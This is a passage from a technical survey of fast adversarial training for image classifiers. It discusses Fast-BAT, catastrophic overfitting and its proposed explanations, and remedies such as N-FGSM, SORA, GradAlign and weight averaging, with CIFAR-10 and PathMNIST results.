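g(z)·(δ − z) − ‖δ − z‖₂²/(2η) over δ in the box,

where g(z) is the input gradient at x + z. The first term is the linear approximation to the gain in loss, and the second penalises long moves. The solution is to take a plain gradient step, z + ηg(z), and clip each coordinate to its limits. The limits keep each coordinate within ε of its original value and within the valid range of pixel values.

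The implicit gradient follows in closed form. If coordinate i lies strictly between its limits, δᵢ changes with the parameters at the rate η∇_θgᵢ. If clipping has put it at a limit, the rate is zero, because a slight change in the gradient alters the length of the raw step but not the clipped result. (The general formula includes the second derivatives of the attack's loss, which Zhang and colleagues set to zero on the grounds that ReLU networks are close to piecewise linear.)

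With gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.05), step size η = 0.4, clipping limit ε = 0.1 and a perturbation that starts at zero, the step before clipping is (0.12, −0.08, 0.02). Clipping reduces the first coordinate to 0.1, which removes its implicit gradient, while the other two keep theirs. The coordinates with the largest gradients, which do the most damage, therefore lose their implicit gradients first. As η grows, more coordinates are clipped, the attack approaches the sign attack, and the implicit gradient disappears.

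When the attacker maximises the training loss itself, multiplying the implicit gradient by the input gradient gives the gradient of η/2 times the sum of gᵢ² over the unclipped coordinates. Fast-BAT thus adds a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the input gradient, leaving out every coordinate at the edge of its range.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the implicit gradient matters even when attacker and trainer use the same loss, because the perturbation has to stay inside the box. This is true of their attack, which only approximately solves the inner maximisation. For an exact attack, the extra term is zero, as Danskin's theorem implies. This also follows from their own optimality conditions, under which any coordinate where the loss has a nonzero slope must be at the edge of the box, where its implicit gradient is zero.

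### Fast-BAT's results

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Each training method used the same budget as the test attacks. The multi-step test attack used 50 steps and ten random restarts. For each method, the researchers kept the version of the network with the best robust accuracy during training. The one-step and two-step baselines both used the gradient's sign and a random start.

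| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | 50-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | One sign step | 82.39% | 45.49% | 41.87% |
| 8/255 | Two sign steps | 81.97% | 44.62% | 41.73% |
| 8/255 | Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 48.83% | 45.19% |
| 8/255 | Seven-step attack | 81.43% | 50.63% | 47.05% |
| 16/255 | One sign step | 44.15% | 21.83% | 12.49% |
| 16/255 | Two sign steps | 68.04% | 24.30% | 15.40% |
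| 16/255 | Fast-BAT | 68.16% | 27.69% | 18.79% |
| 16/255 | Seven-step attack | 61.55% | 31.11% | 22.99% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Fast-BAT gained 3.3 points of accuracy over one-step training against the 50-step attack but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. Each epoch took 61.4 seconds, compared with 23.1 for one-step training. The full run took about 20 minutes. Training with the seven-step attack took about two hours and produced more robust networks at both 8/255 and 16/255. Fast-BAT was also more robust than one-step training regularised by gradient alignment, which reached 47.27% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 26.01% at 16/255.

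The gain at 8/255 does not look like gradient masking, because it holds under AutoAttack and Fast-BAT also did best against attacks computed on three ordinary networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the gain was much smaller, from 43.43% to 44.64%. Catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem at such a small budget, so Fast-BAT has less of it to prevent.

### Where the gain comes from

Fast-BAT changes both the attack and the gradient used for training. Before the main attack step, it takes a warm-up step to obtain the starting point z. Neither step uses the sign. Because Fast-BAT moves each image twice, two-step training is a fairer baseline than one-step training.

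At 16/255, two sign steps account for nearly all of the improvement in clean accuracy and about two-fifths of the improvement against the 50-step attack, but at 8/255 they account for none of the improvement. The rest must come from some combination of the step lengths, the implicit gradient and dropping the sign.

The decisive experiment would be to run Fast-BAT with the same attack and the implicit gradient switched off. Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They did vary the starting point at 16/255, with the implicit gradient switched on each time:

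| Starting point | Clean accuracy | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up step without the sign | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Warm-up step with the sign | 75.30% | 19.42% |
| Random point in the box | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Random corner of the box | 62.19% | 16.50% |

When started from a random point, Fast-BAT was no more robust than ordinary one-step training and suffered catastrophic overfitting, so the implicit gradient is evidently not enough on its own. Changing the starting point changed robust accuracy by up to 11 points, almost twice Fast-BAT's lead over one-step training at this budget.

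The length of the attack step mattered nearly as much. Raising η from 500/255 to 2500/255 increased robust accuracy from 19.02% to 27.69%, but accuracy fell to 25.32% at 3500/255. The researchers adjusted the learning rates to keep the implicit term's coefficient the same, so the change in accuracy comes mainly from the attack. However, a longer step also clips more coordinates, which removes them from the implicit term.

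That coefficient is very small. The true derivative of the attacked loss would use the same learning rate for the implicit term as for the ordinary parameter gradient, but Fast-BAT's default settings give the implicit term about 0.5% of that rate at 8/255 and 1% at 16/255. For an unclipped coordinate that starts at zero, the full implicit gradient would double the first-order regularising pull, whereas these settings increase it by 1% or less. Such a small addition is unlikely to produce a gain of several points.

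One ablation seems to contradict this. Zhang and colleagues report that lowering the implicit term's learning rate from 1.25% to 0.8% of the ordinary rate cut robust accuracy from 27.69% to 20.53%. But three robust accuracies in their table (21.42%, 23.34% and 27.69%) match those in the step-length experiment to the second decimal place. The attack step most likely changed along with the learning rate, in which case the table does not isolate the effect of the implicit gradient.

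Making the implicit gradient more accurate by including the second derivatives also made little difference. Robust accuracy rose from 48.83% to 49.13% at 8/255 and from 27.69% to 27.82% at 16/255, while each epoch took about a third longer.

Results with different activation functions also suggest that the implicit term is not responsible for most of Fast-BAT's gain. The term requires differentiating an input gradient, as explicit gradient penalties do, and those penalties work poorly with ReLUs. If the term produced most of the gain, Fast-BAT's lead over one-step training should be larger with smooth activations, but it was largest with ReLUs. At 8/255 the lead was 3.3 points with ReLUs, compared with 2.4 for Softplus and 1.5 for Swish, which are both smooth. At 16/255 the leads were 5.9, 3.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

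The ablations suggest that most of Fast-BAT's gain comes from the attack. Without the sign, a coordinate with a tiny gradient moves only a little, so a small parameter update no longer moves it from one side of the box to the other. Golgooni and colleagues obtained a similar effect without an implicit gradient by setting small gradient entries to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under assumptions about smoothness and the errors in batch gradients, Fast-BAT approaches a point where the attacked loss has zero gradient, or a small neighbourhood of such a point. Sign-based training has no comparable guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the loss under Fast-BAT's own approximate attack, which may be well below the worst-case loss.

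### Different losses for attacker and trainer

The case for the implicit gradient is stronger in principle when attacker and trainer optimise different losses. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving them different losses. Cross-entropy is a convenient substitute for the error rate in training, because it can only be low if the network makes few mistakes. But a perturbation that raises cross-entropy does not necessarily cause a mistake.

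Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single other class 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose it, even though only the second fools the classifier.

Their attack, BETA, instead maximises how far a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's. It does this separately for each wrong class and keeps the most successful perturbation, so it runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10. Training then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Cevher presents CIFAR-10 learning curves in which training with ten-step BETA avoided robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robust test accuracy late in training that occurred with standard ten-step training.

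If the attack maximises the difference between two class scores but training minimises cross-entropy, Danskin's theorem no longer removes the implicit gradient, even if the attack is exact. At the attack's optimum, the score difference has zero slope along every unclipped coordinate, but cross-entropy depends on all the class scores and can still have a slope there. With only two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the score difference does, so both losses have the same worst perturbation and the problem disappears.

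*AT-Field* (2026) proves that training examples in different batches can form a game in which gradient descent cycles, so even the training loss may not converge. A more accurate derivative of the attack on each image would not necessarily prevent this, because the conflict is between updates for different images.

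## How networks learn to defeat the single-step attack

Gradient-sign training measures the loss at only one corner of the box. A network can keep the loss low at that corner and high elsewhere, which satisfies the training objective but leaves the network open to other attacks. The negative curvature that cancels the gradient penalty is one way to do this.

### A shortcut in the training objective

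An invented example shows why training does not correct the problem. Let t be the fraction of the way from x to the corner that the attack chooses, and suppose that the loss along this line is

0.2 + c·t(1 − t), where c is a positive parameter of the network.

The slope at x is c, so the sign step moves the input to t = 1. The loss there is 0.2, the same as at x, however large c is. With c = 12, the loss halfway along is 3.2. The probability of the correct class is then 4%, so a ten-class network must misclassify that point.

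The derivative of the loss with respect to c is t(1 − t). It is zero at t = 1, so gradient-sign training does not change c. Halfway along the line, at t = 0.5, the derivative is 0.25, so training on that point would shrink c. A multi-step attack with short steps ends near the halfway point because it reverses direction once the slope changes sign.

A network can also become flat at x itself. If the units that would react to a damaging perturbation are switched off at x, g contains no information about them. The attack then follows the small entries that remain in g, and the corner it reaches may do little more harm than a random one. Both shortcuts are forms of gradient masking.

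### Label leaking and the degenerate minimum

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that some networks trained on ImageNet with the standard gradient-sign attack classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They called this label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute g, so the perturbation can carry information about that label.

In two-class logistic regression, for example, the attack adds −ε·sign(w) to every example of one class and +ε·sign(w) to every example of the other, so the added pattern alone identifies the class. A linear model cannot exploit this, but a deep network can learn to recognise the pattern. To avoid this, Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacks that do not use the correct label, such as a step towards the least likely class.

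In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues described a different failure, which they called a degenerate minimum. Training can lower the single-step objective by making the network resist strong perturbations, or by making the attack on that network produce weak ones. In their networks, the loss curved sharply close to the images, which hid the direction in which it really increased. Single-step perturbations computed on another network could therefore do more damage than those computed on the network itself. The 2014 maxout network had shown a slight version of this.

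### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that the failure can be sudden and named it catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to zero, even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the single-step attack rather than to the images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, varying the attack's starting point and step size.

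| Starting point | Step | Clean accuracy | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point in the box | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the box | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the box | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The failed runs can't be identified from their clean accuracy. A step of 16/255 is as wide as the box, so after clipping every coordinate is at its limit, wherever it started. Both failed runs therefore trained almost entirely on corners of the box. Wong and colleagues suggested that training needs examples from the whole box.

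Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They ran a ten-step attack during training but moved each final perturbation to a corner. The resulting networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training and 0% for gradient-sign training. Training only on corners is therefore harmless if the attack finds the right ones.

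They explained the benefit of a random start by the length of the perturbation. For a step of length α from a random point, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255, this is about 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255, and exactly 8/255 for a step of 16/255. The linear approximation is usually more accurate for a shorter perturbation. A plain sign step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. (All three figures come from networks saved before any collapse.)

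Training works at first because an untrained network is fairly close to linear inside the box. Gradient alignment started at 0.85 in a ResNet-18, and it is provably at least 0.5 in a randomly initialised network with one convolutional layer and enough filters and image patches. When alignment collapsed in the ResNet-18, accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the gradient-sign attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

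A random start may only postpone the collapse. In experiments reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. The collapse is also not always permanent. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run with no random start that switched to a multi-step attack for a few batches whenever robustness collapsed. The network recovered each time and was still robust at the end of training.

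### How one filter can cause it

Shallow networks can fail this way too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with four 3 × 3 convolutional filters, ReLUs and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 10/255. The failure appeared around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights and those connecting it to the output kept growing afterwards.

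On a clean image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it were off. Adding a little random noise to the image switched on nearly half of them. Suppose 2% of these units are on for the clean image, 50% are on for the noisy one, and all have equal weight. The cosine between the two input gradients is then at most 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2, even if every unit that was on for the clean image stays on. The gradient at x leaves out most of the units that affect the loss at the attacked point.

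When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the filter was responsible for the collapse. However, they could not find particular filters responsible for it in deep networks.

### The collapse, batch by batch

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show how it collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the plain gradient-sign attack at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs.

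Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a multi-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Measured at checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches.

The direction began to change before robustness fell. In smoothed measurements from three runs, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, though smoothing can make a sudden drop look gradual. Of the images that the network had classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead in score. Images failed in a similar order in a second run.

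After the collapse, a weak multi-step attack was as misleading a test of robustness as the single-step attack. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network. Three such steps can change a coordinate by at most 6/255, which is less than the perturbation budget allows.

Pan then tested whether the collapse lowers the training loss. He compared the current weights with a running average of recent weights, which kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout the collapse. For 12 pairs, he moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every line. On the six lines that ended in collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, yet the training loss was no lower at the end than at the start.

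On this account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. The parameter c in the earlier example behaves the same way.

The drift may be partly rewarded. The straight lines are not the path training followed. Training also used label smoothing of 0.4, which gives part of the target probability to wrong classes and, with ten classes, keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for an ideal network. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a change of a few percent could be a large part of the improvement still possible.

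Pan's attempts to rescue plain gradient-sign training by returning to the averaged weights also failed. He attributes this to a persistent bias in the weights' drift, which eventually shifts the average too. Such a bias suggests that something in training keeps pushing the weights in that direction.

### Networks that fit one step size

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during training at a fixed budget such as 8/255 and attacked it with sign steps of other lengths. A step of 2/255 caused many errors, but a step of 6/255 caused few. When the steps were taken in the opposite direction, the results were reversed. A shorter step can therefore defeat a network that resists a longer one, as in the invented example, where the loss is highest halfway to the corner.

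They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that vary too little in size or direction. The network only needs to lower the loss in the narrow regions these perturbations reach.

Some attacked images have a lower loss than the clean originals. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and links them closely to the onset of collapse. According to Lin, training on an abnormal example further distorts the decision boundary around it, which produces more abnormal examples. Suppressing these examples during training prevented the collapse. This supports Lin's account, but the suppression also discourages the curvature that produces abnormal examples.

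Teymourian and colleagues also detected the change before it was visible in accuracy, by comparing the input gradient that produced the attack with the input gradient at the attacked point. In one run, the cosine between the two began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under the single-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged.

Their results on harder datasets suggest that the collapse lowers clean accuracy, although they say it does not. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, plain gradient-sign training ended with 36.5% clean accuracy and 0.4% under AutoAttack, while their own method reached 84.9% clean accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the gradient-sign network had 16.0% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. The improvement Pan measured on CIFAR-10 evidently does not extend to all collapsed networks.

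### The attack as a learned trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some of the training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. A related technique adds patterns that reveal the labels to all the training images, and the network learns the patterns instead of the objects. Zhao and colleagues regard catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of this related technique, in which the patterns come from the network's own attack.

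Their measurements show label leaking again. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a random start and a budget of 16/255 ended with 39.4% accuracy on clean images, 47.4% under the gradient-sign attack and zero under a ten-step attack. The gradient-sign perturbation made images easier to classify, as one would expect if it carried information about the label.

The evidence that the trigger is a common pattern for each class is less clear. In a CIFAR-10 network, the sign perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart while training was stable, but overlapped almost completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues infer that a separate pathway in the network had come to dominate the input gradient, but perturbations that overlap this much seem unlikely to contain patterns that reveal the class.

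They looked for such patterns by adding a training term that penalises sign perturbations resembling the running average for their class. On CIFAR-10 with a random start, the term prevented collapse and raised accuracy under a 50-step attack from zero to 21.0%. However, the term as they define it depends on the parameters only through the sign function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. It should therefore have no effect on ordinary gradient descent unless the implementation replaces the sign with a smoother function, which makes it unclear what the term changed.

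Two other findings fit the comparison with backdoors better. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard defence against backdoors, temporarily restored stable training. Collapsed networks also had weights far from the typical size in their layer, and penalising such weights prevented collapse.

### Where the explanations conflict

In all these accounts, the collapsed network is strongly curved inside the box, and its gradient at the clean image poorly predicts which perturbations do damage. The accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under the gradient-sign attack fell as the loss under the multi-step attack grew tenfold, whereas Pan found no improvement. These results may both be right, because the first comes from a much smaller network with a larger budget and the second from training with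 heavily smoothed labels.

The sign function's missing derivative might also reconcile them. As the weights change, some attacks switch corners, and over a whole dataset these switches contribute a slope that the computed gradient omits. Training can therefore move the weights without lowering its own objective. Measuring that slope during a collapse would show whether it is large enough to matter.

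Studies also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. One filter was responsible in the smallest network, and Zhao and colleagues suspect a limited set of outlying weights. In Pan's ResNet-18, eight large weight arrays in the later layers accounted for 58% of the change in the weights, measured by squared size. Restoring the 20% of arrays that had changed most raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is evidence against a single faulty component, but not against outliers scattered through many layers.

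Explanations based on a lack of variety in the perturbations also call for caution. The corner experiment rules out the need for perturbations of many sizes, but the ten-step attack could still have produced more varied directions than the single step. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations within a class were less alike in single-step training than in multi-step training, while the network's predictions on the attacked images were more uniform. This fits a network that recognises the attack, but doesn't show that a shortage of directions led it to do so.

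Some proposed explanations of the collapse may describe its consequences rather than its causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These features are less useful to a network that can infer the label from the perturbation, so their loss could result from that shortcut.

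### Is the sign function to blame?

In the corner experiment, which is the best available test, single-step training collapsed and ten-step training did not. Ten-step training lacks the same derivative, because it takes the sign at every step and treats the final perturbation as a constant, so the missing derivative is not enough to cause the failure.

The effect of the budget supports the same conclusion. The sign has no useful derivative at any budget, but on CIFAR-10 single-step training performed about as well as ten-step training up to 6/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found no collapse with a step of 4/255, and more frequent collapse with larger steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training can also collapse, though at larger budgets than single-step training. Collapse seems to depend on how long each step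 is compared with the distance over which the gradient stays informative.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) measure this directly in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*. Their attack recomputes the gradient several times and takes a weighted average of the sign vectors. If the signs never change, the perturbation ends at a corner and has the greatest possible Euclidean length. Each change of sign shortens it. With two equally weighted steps, for example, a fraction q of changed signs reduces the length to √(1 − q) of the maximum, or 71% if half change.

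During gradient-sign training on CIFAR-10, this length dropped at the same time as robustness. It stayed high throughout training on the ten-step version of the attack. That training also uses only sign vectors, yet it avoids the collapse. A two-step version could reveal the change even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

Giving the attack a derivative might not remove the shortcut. Suppose the attack in the invented example moves the input by a distance proportional to the slope c and currently reaches t = 0.9. With the perturbation held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to c is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so training slightly reduces c. Differentiating through the attack adds −0.72, because a larger c moves the input further down the far side of the bump. The total is −0.63, so training would increase c and make the hidden peak higher.

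Some evidence suggests that taking the sign also makes collapse more likely by moving coordinates with tiny gradients as far as all the others. Golgooni and colleagues' method, ZeroGrad, leaves those coordinates alone but keeps the sign for the rest. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, ZeroGrad collapsed in none of three runs, while ordinary single-step training with a random start collapsed in all three.

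ZeroGrad also shortens the perturbation, but that alone probably does not explain why it helps. If 35% of the coordinates are left unchanged, a sign step of 16/255 has the same Euclidean length as a full sign step of about 12.9/255, and plain gradient-sign training already collapses at 8/255. Which coordinates change seems to matter too, and the sign function removes the information needed to choose them.

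## Keeping single-step training robust

Catastrophic overfitting begins when the input gradient at one point no longer indicates which perturbations do damage elsewhere in the box. Remedies change the attack's step, the training loss or the weights. Some keep the loss close to linear inside the box, so the sign step stays accurate. Others allow the loss to curve, or only detect when it does.

### Random starts and unclipped noise

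A random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation and does not make the loss more linear, so it stops protecting the network as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that a random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. On ImageNet at 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs while plain gradient-sign training did not, although the researchers did not repeat this with other random seeds.

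*Make Some Noise* (2022) treats the noise as data augmentation instead of as part of the attack. Its method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise from a range wider than the box, computes the input gradient at the noisy image and takes the sign step from there. It does not clip the total change to the box, because clipping can erase the attack. Suppose the noise moves a coordinate by 1.8ε. A sign step of ε then takes it to 2.8ε or 0.8ε, depending on the gradient. Clipping turns these into ε and 0.8ε, so the two outcomes differ by 0.2ε instead of 2ε. In tests with ε = 8/255, clipping made training much less effective.

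N-FGSM makes larger perturbations than a plain sign step, so shorter perturbations cannot explain why it works. If the noise ranges up to 2ε and is independent of the step, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is √(4/3 + 1)ε, or about 1.5ε, compared with ε for a plain sign step. The collapse of the four-filter network suggests that N-FGSM works because the noise switches on units that the gradient at the clean image leaves out.

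That makes the gradient more informative, but N-FGSM has no term that keeps the loss linear, and it can fail on harder data. Teymourian and colleagues found that it ended with 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on the tissue images of PathMNIST.

### Smaller moves where the gradient is small

ZeroGrad, a method from Golgooni and colleagues, leaves coordinates with small gradient entries unchanged, because the sign step is most likely to move these in the wrong direction when the loss is curved. It adds almost no training time, but it doesn't measure or reduce curvature, so it offers little protection once the curvature is strong enough to flip the signs of large gradient entries too.

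Changing the norm that limits the attack has a similar effect without a cut-off. For the lp norm, which adds up the p-th powers of the absolute coordinates and takes the p-th root, the best first-order perturbation has coordinates proportional to

sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)).

With p = 2 this is the plain gradient, and as p grows it approaches the sign. For the earlier gradient (0.3, −0.2, 0.05), taking p = 3 and scaling the largest change to 0.1 gives δ = (0.1, −0.082, 0.041). The first-order gain is 0.048, compared with 0.044 for the rescaled gradient and 0.055 for the sign step.

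The benefit appears near zero. If the third entry were 0.001 and then changed to −0.001, the sign step would move that coordinate by 0.2, whereas the step with p = 3 would move it by only about 0.012. For any finite p, the perturbation varies continuously as an entry crosses zero, so in a smooth network the attacked loss no longer jumps there. (For p above 2 the perturbation's slope at zero is still infinite.)

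Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use such steps without random noise and adapt p to the gradient. The participation ratio in the title estimates how many coordinates carry most of the gradient. They also tried the step with a noisy start and a consistency term in the loss. In a CIFAR-10 comparison with one random seed, training collapsed at epoch 37 with the sign step but did not collapse with the adaptive step, with everything else the same. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive step on its own collapsed late in training at one setting, so treating small entries more gently does not guarantee stability.

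### Fitting the step to the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the step when it overshoots a peak in the loss on the way to the corner. By the earlier second-order expansion, a step of length α along s = sign(g) raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)sᵀHs. If sᵀHs is negative, the loss along this line peaks at α = ‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs|. Computing H would take too long, but the input gradient at the attacked point, g′, contains the information needed. Since s·g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + αsᵀHs, the peak is at about

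α/(1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁).

The ratio s·g′/‖g‖₁ is 1 for a linear loss and falls as the slope along the attack flattens. In the earlier example of a hidden peak, the slope is c at the clean image and −c at the corner, so the ratio is −1. The formula then halves the step, which lands exactly on the peak.

Obtaining g′ takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass for the parameter gradient only has to continue through the first layer to the input. It arrives too late for the current attack, so SORA uses it for the next batch:

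1. Add uniform noise within the budget to each image and compute g at the noisy image.
2. For each coordinate, draw a step length at random between 0 and the current maximum, and move that far in the direction of sign(g). Clip the result only to the valid range of pixel values.
3. Train on the attacked images, and keep g′ from the backward pass.
4. Update v, a running average of s·g′/‖g‖₁.
5. Set the maximum step for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε.

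The constant 0.02 replaces α in the formula to make the rule more stable. At ε = 8/255 the cap is about 0.063, so the maximum step shrinks only when v falls below 0.68, reaching about 5/255 at v = 0.

The alignment measure PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′, which began to fall shortly before the collapse described earlier. For a short step, 1 − PertAlign is approximately α²/2 times the squared length of the part of Hs/‖g‖₂ perpendicular to g. Curvature that changes only the gradient's length therefore doesn't affect PertAlign. For example, if the slope of a loss with one input falls from 1 to 0.1, the cosine is still 1, but the ratio in the step rule drops to 0.1.

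SORA's adaptive rule rarely reduced the step below the permitted maximum on CIFAR-10, but it kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST. Removing the adaptive step cut PathMNIST accuracy under a ten-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random step lengths made almost no difference. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5% on PathMNIST, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. The competing methods used settings from earlier papers, but a search for better settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

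SORA can make the loss more linear even though it has no curvature penalty, because when an attack lands near a hidden peak in the loss, training can lower that peak.

### Penalising curvature in the loss

GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, directly targets the linearity that the sign step needs. It minimises

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ[1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))],

where δ is the gradient-sign perturbation, η is random noise inside the box and λ sets the penalty's weight. The cosine is the gradient alignment described earlier. Unlike a gradient penalty, this term depends only on the gradient's direction, so greater confidence alone does not lower it.

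On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. It also stayed stable in runs of up to 200 epochs, and its clean accuracy matched that of ten-step training. However, differentiating the cosine requires double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as plain gradient-sign training.

As with an explicit gradient penalty, double backpropagation does not account for ReLUs switching on or off. With a single convolutional filter, the cosine depends only on which units are on at the two points and on their outgoing weights, so the penalty's computed gradient can change the outgoing weights but not the filter. In deep ReLU networks, the part of the gradient that double backpropagation does compute was evidently enough to prevent collapse.

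ELLE, a method from 2024, avoids double backpropagation by using only loss values. It takes two points in the box and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value linear interpolation would give. Both penalties are meant to preserve linearity, but ELLE has been less reliable. In three CIFAR-10 runs by Pan and Yao, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under a ten-step attack, the average was still 50.7% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so testing with that attack alone would have missed the failure.

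You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the existing attack and replace the loss used for training. Let f be the vector of class scores and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) the change that the attack causes in it. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is at most ½ in any direction, so the attacked loss is at most

L(f(x)) + Δ·(p − e) + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

Here p is the vector of class probabilities on the clean image, and e has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Training minimises this bound. The middle term is the first-order change in the loss, and the last term penalises any change in the scores, even one that lowers the loss.

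Suppose a two-class network gives clean scores of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, for a loss of 0.127. If the attack raises the correct score to 3 and lowers the other to −0.5, the ordinary attacked loss falls to 0.030, but the bound rises to 0.261. Training on the bound therefore discourages the network from using the attack as a clue to the label. It does not prevent every shortcut, because if the scores change halfway to the corner and return to their clean values at the corner, Δ is zero and the bound misses the change in between.

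Even so, You and Lee found that networks trained on the bound generally had less curvature at clean images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 45.8% to 47.3% for GradAlign. It lengthened N-FGSM training from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. It also raised accuracy for ten-step training, from 48.3% to 49.9%, so the benefit does not depend on single-step attacks failing. But for random-start training, the bound lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of the random-start attacks, since smoothing the loss around them does little good.

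### Returning to averaged weights

The simplest response to a collapse is to stop training. Wong and colleagues suggested testing a small batch of training images with a multi-step attack and stopping when accuracy drops. This detects the loss of robustness but does not restore it, and the network may still be undertrained at that point. At a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from random-start training with early stopping and 30.7% from ten-step training.

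Pan lets training continue from an earlier state. The program keeps a running average of the weights, giving the newest weights a share of 0.05% at each update. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in healthy runs, but it was at least 9.6 points below in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse.

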